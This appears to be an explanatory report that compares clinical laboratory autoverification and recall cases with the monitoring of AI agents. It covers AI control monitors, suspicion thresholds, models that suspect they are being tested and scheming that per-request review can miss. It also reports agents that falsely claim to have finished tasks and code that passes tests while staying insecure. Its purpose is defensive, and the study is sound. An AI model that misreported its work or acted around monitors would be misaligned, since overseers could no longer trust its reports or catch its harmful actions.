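So far the harmful actions have come from mistakes, misread permissions or someone else's attack. Anthropic lists a fourth possibility, a misaligned model pursuing its own goal. It wrote in March that it didn't see this in practice, although it checks every model it releases for misalignment.

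In AI control, a type of safety work, researchers suppose that a capable model may be working against the people who oversee it, and ask whether the monitors, permissions and human reviewers around it would still prevent serious harm. They don't have to settle whether the model is trustworthy. OpenAI takes a similar position in describing its automated code reviewer, saying that developers have to check the work of systems that write code because they can't assume those systems are trustworthy or correct.

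The assumption changes what counts as evidence. For an agent's honest mistakes, a monitor's past recall is a reasonable guide to its future recall. But if a model were choosing its actions with the monitor in mind, recall on honest mistakes and a long record without incidents would both be weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch its harmful actions. Control researchers therefore test a monitor against people or models deliberately trying to cause harm in a test environment, and judge it by its worst results instead of its average. These tests also have limits. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a recent model often suspected it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

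A monitor used this way gives each action a suspicion score, and people review those above a threshold. The cost rule for confidence thresholds needs an estimate of what an escaped error costs, which is hard to supply for a model working against its operator. A common alternative is to start from the amount of review available. If *N* is the number of actions in a day and *B* is the number that people can review, the threshold τ is the score for which

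share of actions scoring above τ = *B*/*N*

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and its reviewers have eight hours in total to check them. At two minutes per action, they can review 240, or 2.4%. The company therefore sets the threshold at the score that 2.4% of actions exceed. It can find that score from ordinary traffic, without any examples of harmful actions.

The budget fixes how much people read, but the share of harmful actions that score above the threshold still has to be measured. A fair comparison of two monitors uses the same budget for both, so that each refers the same number of actions, because a monitor that refers 8% of actions will catch more than one that refers 0.5%.

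Anthropic's figures for honest overreach give a rough estimate of how much additional review would help. In the earlier example of 10 harmful actions in 10,000, both stages together held about 48 actions, 8.3 of them harmful. The first stage alone would hold about 860, 9.3 of them harmful. A company that can review 240 actions a day could read the 48 and a random 192 of the roughly 810 that only the first stage flagged. Those 192 would contain a harmful action about once every four days, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. Reviewers might find more if the monitor ranked the 810 by suspicion and they read the most suspicious first.

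A fixed threshold can also send reviewers more actions than they can read. If a model update triples the number of actions scoring above the threshold, a team that can read 240 will receive 720. The company then has to hold the rest until someone is free or stop the agents. Releasing unread actions to clear the queue would remove the protection when the monitor is flagging unusually many of them.

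Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming", in which a model strategically hides its intentions. The reviewer judges one request at a time, when the agent asks to leave the sandbox, and a scheming model's request might not reflect what it is doing. OpenAI recommends additional monitoring, including of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines Auto-review with sandboxing, separate identities for agents and logging of their actions.

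Claude Code's classifier never receives that reasoning, which Anthropic considers an advantage. A rule about the action could still stop a model whose reasoning concealed its aims, while a monitor that reads the reasoning might notice a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless. Using both checks helps only if they miss different things, which an operator can find out by testing them on the same cases, as Anthropic did with its testers and classifier.

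Monitors can also examine finished work. OpenAI's code reviewer automatically checks every proposed code change inside the company. OpenAI found that it caught more problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run the code. This kind of review suits the invoice repair better than another check on individual commands. But judging finished work is harder than judging whether a command is allowed, and models often do it badly when an agent reports success on a task it hasn't completed.

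## Silent failures: what audits and recalls found

A silent failure is one that raises no usable alarm, so the output looks normal. This happens, for example, when an agent reports an unfinished task as done. A check can also fail silently, which is often worse because every error it should have stopped goes through until someone notices. Laboratories have a longer public record of such faults than agent developers do, because regulators publish recalls of laboratory software.

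### Faults in laboratory release software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists recalls of medical devices, including the middleware that releases test results. Customers usually keep recalled software, and the manufacturer writes to them to describe the fault and suggest a workaround until a corrected version is ready.

Burst red cells, bilirubin or fat in a sample can distort some test results. Roche's middleware, cobas infinity, can flag results from those tests and hold them until the analyser has measured these substances, before releasing or rejecting them. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Cobas infinity central lab; Cobas infinity core* (2021) describes a software error that removed the flag under certain conditions. The program could then release a potassium result from a sample with many burst red cells without a warning. The recall began in December 2020 and covered 76 US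 licences.

In April 2025 Beckman Coulter began a worldwide recall of its middleware, REMISOL Advance. FDA (2025) explains that if a patient's date of birth was missing or set to 1 January 1900, the program could treat the patient as a newborn. The measured result stayed correct, but the program compared it with the wrong limits. Newborns normally have much more bilirubin than adults, for example, so the program could release an adult's result that it would have held under adult limits.

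The fault came from how REMISOL handled missing birth dates, which could be left empty or entered as 1 January 1900. Beckman Coulter's *Vigtig sikkerhedsmeddelelse (FSN)* (2025), a safety notice to Danish customers, explains that REMISOL can receive orders through either of two drivers, the programs that translate messages from the laboratory information system. One driver handled an empty date correctly but read 1 January 1900 as an age of 0 days, and the other did the reverse. A laboratory that tested its driver with only one kind of missing date could easily have found nothing wrong. Health Canada's *REMISOL Advance* lists 16 affected versions, from 1.1 to 2.3, which suggests that the fault survived many updates.

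Beckman Coulter offered two workarounds. A laboratory could make sure that REMISOL had default rules for patients of unknown age, or it could change the placeholder date to 2 January 1900. The second option gives the patient a recorded age of about 125, so adult limits apply. They would presumably also apply to a newborn whose birth date nobody had entered, so the default rules seem safer.

The third fault affected quality control, which is supposed to stop all releases when an analyser goes wrong. FDA (2020) reports that CentraLink, a data management system from Siemens, could assign a control result to the wrong lot of control material. Each lot has its own expected value. Suppose that one lot should measure 4.0 mmol/L of potassium and another 4.4. If the analyser reads 10% too high, the first lot will measure 4.4 and should clearly fail, but it will pass if CentraLink assigns the result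 to the second lot. FDA warned that laboratories could report wrong patient results if a failed control appeared to pass and nobody noticed when reviewing the controls.

These notices establish that the faults existed and how they worked. None gives the number of wrong results that laboratories released, so the notices don't establish how much harm the faults did.

### Errors that affect many patients

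A faulty setting or program affects everyone tested until someone corrects it, while a person who misreads a result usually affects one patient. *An Interview with Nikola Baumann, PhD, DABCC* (Fantz) includes a rare count of such widespread errors from the Mayo Clinic's central laboratory, which Baumann then directed. In one year the laboratory reported more than 5.4 million results and detected 15 testing errors that each affected more than 20 patients. Staff corrected most of them in real time.

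Spot checks are a poor way to find errors like these. If one error spoiled 100 results, a random sample of 10,000 from the whole year would have only a 17% chance of including any of them. Methods that follow results as they come in, such as a running average or the Ankara alarm based on failed delta checks, are much more likely to detect the error because the wrong results arrive close together.

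The 15 also include only the errors that the laboratory detected. Baumann was encouraged when the recorded error rate rose, because it meant staff were catching more errors. Baumann also thought that laboratories with the lowest error rates might be the worst at detecting errors. Doctors are good at spotting doubtful results, but many repeat the test, get a plausible answer and never tell the laboratory.

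A far larger failure happened in England in 2021. Immensa, a private company, ran PCR tests for Covid-19 in Wolverhampton under a government contract. PCR detects the virus's genetic material, and the laboratory sets thresholds that decide how strong a signal counts as positive. According to UKHSA's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*, Immensa's staff set those thresholds wrongly. (UKHSA is the UK Health Security Agency, which took over the national testing programme, NHS Test and Trace, during the incident.)

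Between 2 September and 12 October the laboratory tested 417,000 samples and reported about 9,000 as positive, when UKHSA would have expected about 52,000. UKHSA later lowered its estimate of the false negatives from 43,000 to 39,000. If that figure is right and the 9,000 were real infections, the laboratory missed about four in five of the infections it should have found.

This case shows how a wrong limit can produce false negatives that a reader couldn't have spotted from a single report, because they look exactly like true ones. It wasn't a failure of autoverification as such, since the investigation attributed the errors to the settings and didn't describe any release software.

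Immensa had passed its checks before the work began. On 26 August NHS Test and Trace marked all 34 criteria on its audit form as approved. Immensa's validation report, dated the same day, showed perfect agreement with other laboratories' results. The investigators couldn't tell whether the validation was too insensitive to reveal the wrong thresholds or whether staff changed the thresholds afterwards. The programme had asked for a full verification report within 14 days of the start, but the investigators found no record that it arrived.

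A daily email also contained evidence of a problem. It listed each laboratory's turnaround times, void samples and positivity rate, the share of its tests that were positive. Immensa's reported rate was below 1% on most days, although UKHSA's later estimate implies that it should have averaged about 12%. On some days in late September, the reported rate reached as high as 18.9%. Nobody was actively monitoring these figures, because the rate also depends on where the samples come from. People with symptoms test positive more often than people taking routine workplace tests.

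Variation between laboratories is a reason not to investigate small differences, but it doesn't justify ignoring a rate this low on about 10,000 tests a day. Comparing each type of sample with the same type at other laboratories would have accounted for most of the variation.

People outside the laboratory noticed the problem first, many of them after testing positive with a lateral flow test at home and then receiving a negative PCR result. NHS Test and Trace declared a formal incident on 22 September, but UKHSA didn't suspend the laboratory until 12 October, 20 days later. Several teams had looked into the reports separately, and the investigators concluded that the teams could have found the cause sooner from information already available. ITV News' *Investigators estimate 20 deaths and 55,000 infections linked to blunder in Wolverhampton* (2022) gives the official estimate of the harm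 in its title. Most of that harm would have fallen on people who never used the laboratory but caught the virus from someone with a false negative.

### Twenty-two incidents in one agent system

For agents, the closest equivalent to a recall notice is an operator's published account of the system's failures. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, the independent researcher Wei Wu (2026) gives such an account for a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner summaries and answers through WhatsApp and Discord. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 "governance checks", which compare its code and settings with written rules. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days, in which the system was failing while every automated indicator showed it was healthy.

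| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system or other software behaves unexpectedly | 1, plus 6 lesser events | A standard command was missing on the Mac that ran the system, so a protective program reported every tool as unavailable |
| The code makes a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and then ran without its filter for five days |
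| The error message disappears or loses its cause | 5 | An alert gave only a generic server error when the real cause was a used-up quota |
| A language model turns an error into plausible text | 4 | The system sent its owner an analysis of a crisis that never happened |
| Someone misses a step, or a diagnostic tool can't see the problem | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

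The invented crisis began with a malformed character in a web page, which cut short a request to a language model and caused the server to return an error. A logging function wrote the error message to the same output as the job's data, so the next program saved it as a finding. Another model then looked for themes in the saved findings and wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The owner received the analysis as a routine summary. Sending error messages to a separate output would have kept this one out of the findings.

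An AI agent can produce a wrong output and also write an explanation that makes it convincing. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible". Laboratory software has no real counterpart, since a faulty analyser may produce a wrong number but doesn't write an explanation to support it.

The 60-day failure was in a backup to an external disk. The operating system was denying both the scheduled job and the diagnostic tools access to the disk. The tools returned nothing, and the investigation recorded this as normal. Wu rejected six explanations before finding the cause in the operating system's log. In general, the failures that went unnoticed longest occurred where simple components connected, such as the step from finished code to a running schedule, and no test covered those connections.

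Some of the governance checks were broken. The program that ran them looked for each check's instructions in one field of a file, but 67 checks, about 8% of the total, had their instructions in a field with another name. For months, the program ran an empty instruction for each of these checks and recorded a pass. Wu discovered the fault when a new check passed even though Wu had deliberately broken something to confirm that it would fail.

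Wu also audited the governance checks against the first 15 incidents. The checks in place beforehand could not have fully prevented any of them and would have given partial warning of two. Twelve involved something nobody had thought to check. The checks added afterwards would have stopped 13 of the 15 (87%) from happening again, counting checks that were at least half effective.

The zero is weak evidence of how often the checks prevent failures, because Wu included only incidents that had passed every automated indicator, which excluded any error the checks had stopped. The 87% is also Wu's own judgement of Wu's repairs. The finding about the 12 unforeseen problems is more useful because it shows where the next check has to come from. A check usually encodes a failure that someone has already seen or imagined, so using the existing checks more carefully wouldn't have covered these 12.

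People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the system's output and noticing, for instance, that a summary looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Wu's figure is a share of the failures that were discovered, so it doesn't measure how often readers catch a failure and need not conflict with the poor results of Anthropic's testers. The owner may have read many faulty summaries before noticing a problem. Reading a finished summary that one has asked for is also easier than judging an isolated command. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as an ordinary user would.

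All these figures come from one system over eight weeks. Wu classified the incidents together with Claude, which had also helped build the system and write the paper, and no independent person repeated the classification. Failures still silent when the study ended are missing from the figures, so the longest silence may exceed 60 days.

### False success

False success is an agent's claim to have finished a task when the state of the system shows that it hasn't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for such claims in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. At the end of each run, software compares the database with what it should contain, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.

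Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. A person who read 200 of them agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, gives false successes as a share of all runs that either succeeded or falsely claimed to have.

| Setting | Failed runs | False successes among failures | False successes among apparent successes |
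|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

The last column matters more for deciding what to release. An operator who accepted every airline run that looked successful would be wrong roughly one time in nine.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the system's state independently, which may be why so few false claims survived. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one of the three settings worked this way, and it produced just 15 false successes. Telecom tasks may also differ in other ways that make failure harder to overlook.

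False success also varied widely by model, accounting for 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model tended to write reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. On AppWorld, a benchmark where coding agents use personal apps such as email and payments, false successes made up 75.8% of 1,879 failures. That figure covers only agents that recorded a verdict and sometimes admit failure. Advani excluded two agent designs that record success whenever they finish.

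Advani tested whether five models, each given five kinds of instruction, could judge from the record of a run whether the agent had succeeded. He measured how well they told false successes from real ones using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. On the customer-service tasks, the best score was 0.64, reached when the judge could not see the agent's closing message. The same judge scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, which the agent never had.

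The judges seem to have taken confident closing words as evidence that the work was complete. They could read the record but not query the database. They were also older models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a current model might do better.

A much simpler program reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. It counts words and pairs of words, then feeds the counts into decision trees trained on labelled runs. If an operator reviews the 10% of runs it ranks as most suspicious, those runs will include 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs reviewed will be false successes. Advani reports that the best judge caught 13% of the false successes, and that 58% of the runs it flagged were false successes.

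Those two pairs of figures aren't directly comparable because nearly half the runs in the judge's test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the detector's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs in its test could have found only about a fifth of the false successes. If the judge had the same error rates on the detector's mix of runs, it would flag about 8% of runs to find the same 13% of false successes, and only about one in nine flags would be correct. The detector therefore does perform better, and the 58% figure greatly overstates how precise the judge would be in use.

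Even the detector isn't accurate enough to decide alone which work to release. After it flagged the top 10% of runs, about one in 46 of the rest would still be a false success, compared with one in 14 without it. It also depends on the vocabulary of its training data. A detector trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored below 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the score to between 0.79 and 0.83. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, the detector's verdict changed in 20% to 25% of cases. An agent rewarded in training for passing the detector could presumably learn to write that way.

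Similar detectors scored 0.95 on AppWorld, but there they only had to separate false successes from failures the agent had admitted, which an operator can do by reading the agent's status report. The AppWorld test didn't include the harder problem of separating false successes from real successes.

### Work that passes its tests

Running the code gives better evidence than the agent's closing message, but only about what the tests cover. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, September 2026) examined this in seven agent frameworks, all using the small model GPT-4o-mini. The study gave each framework 150 tasks that required it to write or repair code securely, and collected 1,030 usable traces (records of the agents' work) in total.

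In 252 traces, the code passed its functional tests but a security scanner or a risk score flagged it. Bai and a colleague reviewed these cases and confirmed 170 as silent failures. In 82 of them, the agent had left out a protection that the task required. In 52 it had added a new weakness, and in 36 it had tried to fix the problem but hadn't done enough. For example, one agent had to repair a program that built a system command from a user's input. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The code still passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

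The 170 cases are 16.5% of the traces, but that isn't an estimate of how often agents write insecure code, because Bai and colleagues chose tasks to find varied failures and current models are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini. The count also leaves out any weakness that neither the scanner nor the risk score flagged.

Some of the frameworks included a reviewing agent, which let the weakness through in at least 87 of the 170 cases. In one, the planning agent omitted a restriction on which files a user could request, the coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result after checking that it did everything in the plan. The reviewers' catch rate can't be calculated from these figures, because the 170 cases exclude any weakness they caught and fixed. The cases do show that adding a reviewer doesn't supply a missing check when the reviewer has the same incomplete idea of the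 task.

An answer can be right even when the work behind it is wrong. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 100 questions by writing database queries, under three sets of instructions. It got 20 to 24 answers right under each set, and between 46% and 59% of those came from queries that failed checks of their logic. For instance, a query might fail to exclude trial accounts and still name the right region because those accounts happen not to change the ranking this quarter. The same query could give a wrong answer next quarter. The percentages represent only 11 to 13 answers for each set of instructions, and the checks compared each query with a reference version, so they may have rejected some valid alternatives.

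### Why a failed check looks like a passed one

The laboratory and agent cases have three mechanisms in common, and a different test reveals each one.

| What goes wrong | Laboratory case | Agent case | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check reads a wrong input | A missing birth date becomes an age of 0 days | Empty output from a blocked diagnostic tool counts as normal | Submit an output with a value missing and see whether the system holds it |
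| The check doesn't run | The software removes the flag that makes it wait | 67 checks run an empty instruction | Plant an error that the check should stop |
| The check relies on the output's own account | A critical result appears to confirm itself | A judge accepts the agent's closing message | Plant a false claim of success and see whether the system compares it with the records |

**Wrong inputs** are hard to notice because the check does what its author intended. In REMISOL, the rule that compares a result with the limits for the patient's age worked correctly, but the age was wrong. Alarms can also be wrong inputs. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall cobas infinity central lab / cobas infinity core license* (2020) concerns versions that translated alarms incorrectly, so a sound rule could still respond to the wrong alarm.

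Many of these faults come from treating "unknown" as an ordinary value. Software should record "none", "not known" and "not allowed to look" as different answers, and hold the output for the last two. In the refund example, a missing spending limit could reach the program as zero, which would hold every refund, or as no limit at all, which would release every one. Holding every refund would produce complaints within a day, but releasing every one might go unnoticed until someone lost money, so an operator should test for that mistake.

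When a check reports no failures, it may have found nothing wrong or it may never have run. One safeguard is to require a record that each check ran on the output in question, and to hold that output if any record is missing. This would have caught the lost flag in cobas infinity if the record had to include the sample-quality measurement. It wouldn't have caught the problem with Wu's 67 checks, which ran but contained no instructions.

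A long series of passes can also be a warning that a check may have stopped working. By the rule of three, a check that normally stops one output in 100 needs testing if it stops none of 300. When errors are rare, planting an error is quicker than waiting for such a series. One planted error is enough to expose a check that does nothing, though measuring a check's catch rate takes many.

Other checks fail to run because they never receive the output. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, project file edits skip the classifier. A planted error will reveal this only if it enters the system by the same route as real work. A tester who fed the error directly to the classifier would learn that the classifier works, but not that the edits never reach it.

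Operators can also write rules that never work. FDA's *Normand-Info S.A.S.U. recalls Normand Remisol Advance Data Manager* covers versions of REMISOL whose instructions didn't explain well enough how to program and test rules, so laboratories could be relying on rules that nobody had validated properly.

An output's own account of how it was produced can be wrong. Laboratories often check a critical result with a second measurement before acting on it. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall CentraLink Data Management System* (2015) describes a setup in which the original result could overwrite itself, so that the repeat result never appeared. A wrong critical value would then look as if a second measurement had confirmed it. Similarly, when a call to a language model failed in one of Wu's jobs, the job sent leftover headings in place of a review and still recorded that the model had done the work.

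The remedy is to check the agent's claim against information the agent didn't write. If an agent reports refunding €84, ordinary software can query the payment service to confirm that €84 went to the right account. Advani likewise recommends comparing the claim directly with the state of the system when the stakes are high, and using text-based detectors only to choose what people should review. In England, the home tests happened to provide such a check because they measured the same infection separately.

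Comparing a claim with the system's records works only when someone can specify what the records should contain. That is easy for a refund but much harder for a secure program or a good summary. For programs and summaries, the evidence so far favours using specialised tests, such as a security scan, and having a person regularly read the finished work.

A broken check may already have released wrong results by the time it is found. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall REMISOL Advance* (2026) describes a fault in version 2.5 that could replace the final result of a combined test with the result of one of its parts. One of the affected tests looks for both an HIV protein and antibodies to the virus, so a negative result for one part could hide a positive result for the other. Beckman Coulter told laboratories with the affected setup to stop automatically releasing results from these tests and to review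 those already released. If the analyser no longer had the data, the laboratory was to discuss a new sample with the patient's doctor.

An agent's operator would have to do the same, and the amount of released work to go back through depends on when the check was last known to work. If the operator plants an error every week and the check misses the latest one, that amount is about a week's work. Wu's 67 checks had never been tested this way, so their passes could not be trusted for any period.

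## How release is earned, checked and withdrawn

An operator that regularly plants errors knows when a check last worked. It can use the same kind of evidence to decide when a system may start releasing outputs and when it has to stop. Kingmed, a group of clinical laboratories in China, has software that makes both decisions by counting.

### A counter that switches release on and off

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, describe the software, which releases about 80,000 reports a day. Until a test has earned automatic release, its rules only colour the screen, green for a pass and red for a fail, and a person issues the report. Release is earned as follows:

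1. A technician writes a rule, and the software labels it "pending verification".
2. When the rule applies to a real report, the software highlights its decision in purple and asks the technician whether it is correct. If so, the rule becomes "verified". If not, the technician deletes it and writes another, because the software doesn't let anyone edit an existing rule.
3. Once technicians have verified every rule for a test, the laboratory sets a target for that test, such as 3,000 reports.
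4. Each time the rules pass a report and a person issues it unchanged, the count rises by one.
5. When every test on a report has exceeded its target, the software releases the report itself if it passes the rules.
6. If a person changes a report that the rules had passed, the software asks why. If a rule misfired, a limit was badly chosen or a rule was missing, the count for that test returns to zero and automatic release stops.

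Step 2 checks that each rule does what its author meant. The counter then checks whether the rules together cover everything a reviewer would look for.

Technicians tested 833 rules covering 30 tests and deleted 51 of the rules (6.1%). Human error accounted for 63.3% of the failures, such as typing a capital letter where the rule needed a lowercase one, which stopped the rule from ever giving a warning. Another 24.9% involved unusual report screens, such as the one for pathology, which needed extra code. The rest came from faults in the program (8.4%) and incompatible software (3.4%). These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 51 rules, so Jin and colleagues may have counted failures differently.

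The counter then revealed gaps in the rules for six of the 30 tests. The limit for urea was too wide. The blood-count rules used earlier results only from the same day, so the delta check had little to compare. Levels of the hormone cortisol rise and fall over the day, but no rule checked when staff had taken the sample. Of 47 recorded changes to reports, 18 required a new rule and 15 a different limit. None came from a misfiring rule, which suggests that step 2 had removed most misfiring rules.

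However, a rule can pass step 2 without ever stopping a result. In Jin and colleagues' example, a rule should stop any result of 5 or more for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. The rule lets a result of 1.8 through, and the technician can then mark the rule as verified. A rule that did nothing would have passed the same test, as Wu's empty checks did. A better procedure would require at least one case that the rule should stop and one that it should pass.

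The software also saves only part of the work. It cut the time needed to validate the hepatitis B tests on 3,000 reports from 452 hours to 275, but the saving came from record-keeping and analysis. People still spent 240 hours reading the reports, or nearly five minutes on each.

### What a clean run of 3,000 establishes

By the rule of three, 3,000 outputs without an error put the error rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a share *s*, the bound becomes

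*r* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *s*)

With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the bound is 3 / (3,000 × 0.136), or about 0.7%. At that error rate, the 3,000 outputs would contain about 22 errors, and there would be a 5% chance that nobody noticed any of them.

Laboratory staff may well do better than those testers. But Kingmed's counter counts a careless click the same as a careful approval, and the green screen shows reviewers the software's verdict before they have formed their own. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people checking results by hand are prone to inertia.

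Seeded errors, which are known errors planted among the outputs, give an estimate of *s*, the share of errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 90 of 100 seeded errors, the true catch rate is probably at least 82%, and 3,000 approvals with no errors found imply that the agent's error rate is below about 0.12%. If a reviewer catches only 14, the true catch rate could be as low as 8%, and the same 3,000 approvals raise that limit to about 1.3%. Without seeded errors, the two reviewers' approval records could look identical.

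Resetting the count after each error causes a different problem, because it gives a bad system repeated chances to pass. Suppose a set of rules lets through one error in 1,000 reports, reviewers notice every error, and nobody improves the rules. Each attempt at 3,000 consecutive reports without an error has a 5% chance of success, but with repeated attempts the system would reach the target after about 19,000 reports on average.

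Kingmed's staff respond to a reset by adding or changing rules, which should improve the next attempt. An operator can also raise the target after each reset. With a first target of 3,700, a system this bad has a 2.5% chance of passing, and each additional 700 halves that chance. Raising the target by 700 each time therefore keeps its chance of ever passing below 5%.

Jin and colleagues also report that the software had released over 3.5 million reports since 2019 "without a single clinical complaint". At 80,000 a day, that is only about six weeks of releases, so the figure probably covers just some of the tests. The lack of complaints makes frequent, obvious errors unlikely, but the error rate it can rule out depends on how often clinicians report wrong results. If they report one in 20, the error rate is probably below one in 58,000. If they report one in 1,000, the error rate could be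 as high as one in 1,200. The record therefore doesn't support their conclusion that autoverification caused no defects in two years.

### What regulators and accreditors require

Kingmed's laboratories work under a Chinese standard, the National Health Commission's *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Quantitative Test Results* (2018). Many laboratories elsewhere seek accreditation, for which inspectors check them against published requirements. Two widely used sets are the College of American Pathologists' *Laboratory General Checklist* (2016) and the International Organization for Standardization's standard for medical laboratories, ISO 15189 (2022).

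| | National Health Commission | College of American Pathologists | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | At least three months and/or 50,000 reports | Validation with samples that challenge the rules | Validation and approval of the criteria |
| After a change | Validation, with the amount left to the laboratory | Validation suited to the change | Verification if the change could put patients at risk |
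| Routine checks | Yearly, over at least 10 working days and/or 5,000 released reports | Testing at least once a year | Regular review |
| Records | A mark on each automatically released report | Which results the system released, and when | When the system held a result, and who reviewed it |
| Suspension | A switch that works at any time | A procedure for rapid suspension | Rapid suspension when necessary |

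Because the Chinese minimums are joined by "and/or", a laboratory could stop after either 50,000 reports or three months. If reviewers noticed every error, 50,000 reports without one would put the error rate below about one in 17,000. A laboratory that issues 100 reports a day would have only about 9,000 reports after three months, which, if also free of errors, would put the rate below about one in 3,000.

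Even 50,000 reports may not include every fault, so the National Health Commission advises laboratories to simulate any that are missing. For example, if no real report shows more direct bilirubin than total bilirubin, the laboratory makes one up and confirms that the rules stop it. Rimac and colleagues recommend testing every limit with values above, below and exactly at it, and testing a report with a missing result. The College of American Pathologists requires the system to hold any result with a warning flag it doesn't recognise. An agent's operator could likewise hold any output that comes with an unfamiliar error message.

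Rules also change after validation. *Auto-verification rules* (2019), an article in the trade magazine MLO, warns that several people may edit a laboratory's rules and introduce problems that nobody notices. Since 2021 the College has required laboratories to keep a record of their current rules, and Goodman and Sarewitz (2021), in *2021 CAP Accreditation Checklists Update*, advise a formal process for keeping that record up to date. The checklist edition released in December 2025 also requires laboratories to identify and control risks in advance. According to Newitt (2026), in *2025 checklist*, they should begin doing so when they introduce a new method, instrument or workflow.

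### Perfect agreement and missed abnormalities

The National Health Commission requires validation to show 100% correctness. In *Validation and application of autoverification rules for blood analysis*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 35 rules on 50,007 emergency blood counts at a hospital laboratory in Jinan and rated the rules 100% correct. They then used a microscope to examine 500 randomly chosen samples that the rules had passed. The rules had missed something in 11 of these samples (2.2%), which the laboratory should have held but released.

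The two figures presumably measure different things. A set of rules can match the laboratory's instructions perfectly, and give the same decisions as everyone who reads the report, even when the blood contains abnormal cells that the report doesn't show. Lyu and colleagues decided beforehand to accept a miss rate of up to 5%, so the system passed.

Another Chinese hospital obtained a similar result a year after its rules went live. *Periodic revalidation of autoverification for blood analysis and its suitability evaluation* (2020) reports that staff examined 300 released samples under the microscope and found that 6 (2%) should have been held. The published false-negative rate is 1% because it divides those 6 by 600 samples, half of which the rules had held. If 2% is right, about 6,700 of the 332,971 samples released in six months should have been held, but with only 300 checked, the number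 could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,500 to 14,000.

Both hospitals found these errors by looking at the blood again instead of rereading the report. For an agent, the equivalent is checking the finished work rather than the agent's summary of it.

The timing of checks matters as much as the method. Checking 5,000 released reports during one two-week period each year could leave a fault undetected for most of the year. Checking about 100 a week takes roughly the same effort. If a fault spoiled one report in ten, the first week's sample would almost certainly include an example. If it spoiled one in 100, the chance of sampling an example would be about 63% in the first week and 98% within four weeks.

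### A counter for refunds

The refund agent is a convenient example because its actions are frequent, similar and limited in size. Suppose its operator wants to release refunds of up to €200 to accounts that have paid the company before. Each other kind of action would need its own counter, as each of Kingmed's tests has.

1. The operator tests the rules on a copy of the payment system. It tries refunds of €199.99, €200 and €200.01, one to an unknown account and one with the billing record missing.
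2. A person then decides on every real refund. The software records what the rules would have done, but shows it only after the person has decided.
3. The operator mixes in seeded errors that the rules would pass, such as a refund calculated from the wrong invoice. The software makes sure that no seeded refund is ever paid.
4. When the rules would have passed a real refund and the person approves it unchanged, the counter rises by that person's catch rate on the seeds. A reviewer who catches 90% adds 0.9, and one who catches 13.6% adds 0.136.
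5. When the person finds an error that the rules would have passed, the counter returns to zero and the target rises.
6. Automatic release starts when the counter reaches the target.

Kingmed resets its counter only when the rules are at fault. For an agent, any wrong refund that the rules would have passed should reset the counter, whether the mistake came from the agent, the billing data or the rules, because the customer would have received the wrong amount in each case. A refund that the reviewer stopped because the customer had withdrawn the request need not reset it. Someone other than the reviewer should confirm the reason for stopping a refund, since a reviewer who is tired of approving refunds has a motive to choose a reason that keeps the counter running.

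The target should depend on what an error costs. If a wrong refund loses at most €200 and a review costs €5, releasing refunds without review is cheaper once the error rate is below 2.5%. By the earlier reasoning, that requires a first target of about 150 refunds. For an error rate below 0.1%, the target would be 3,700 refunds, or about 4,100 if the reviewer catches 90% of errors. Reaching 4,100 takes about six weeks at 100 refunds a day. At ten a day it takes more than a year, and the model would probably change before the count reached the target.

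Errors can come in groups, so 150 error-free refunds from a single week are weak evidence. The operator should therefore require both a minimum period and a minimum count, rather than accept either one as the Chinese standard does.

Once release begins, the operator keeps checking a random sample and planting errors. The operator also needs to record the time of every release, the evidence used, and the versions of the model, prompt and rules, so that if they find a fault later, they can tell which refunds it affected.

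| What happens | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| A sampled refund is wrong, for a reason that could affect others | Stops release, resets the counter and looks for similar refunds |
| The rules pass a seeded error that they should stop | Stops release and checks refunds made since the rules last caught that kind of seed |
| Someone lowers the limit to €150 | Tests the new limit and keeps the count |
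| Someone raises the limit to €300 | Starts a new count for refunds between €200 and €300 |
| The model, its tools or its prompt changes | Returns to human approval and starts a new count |

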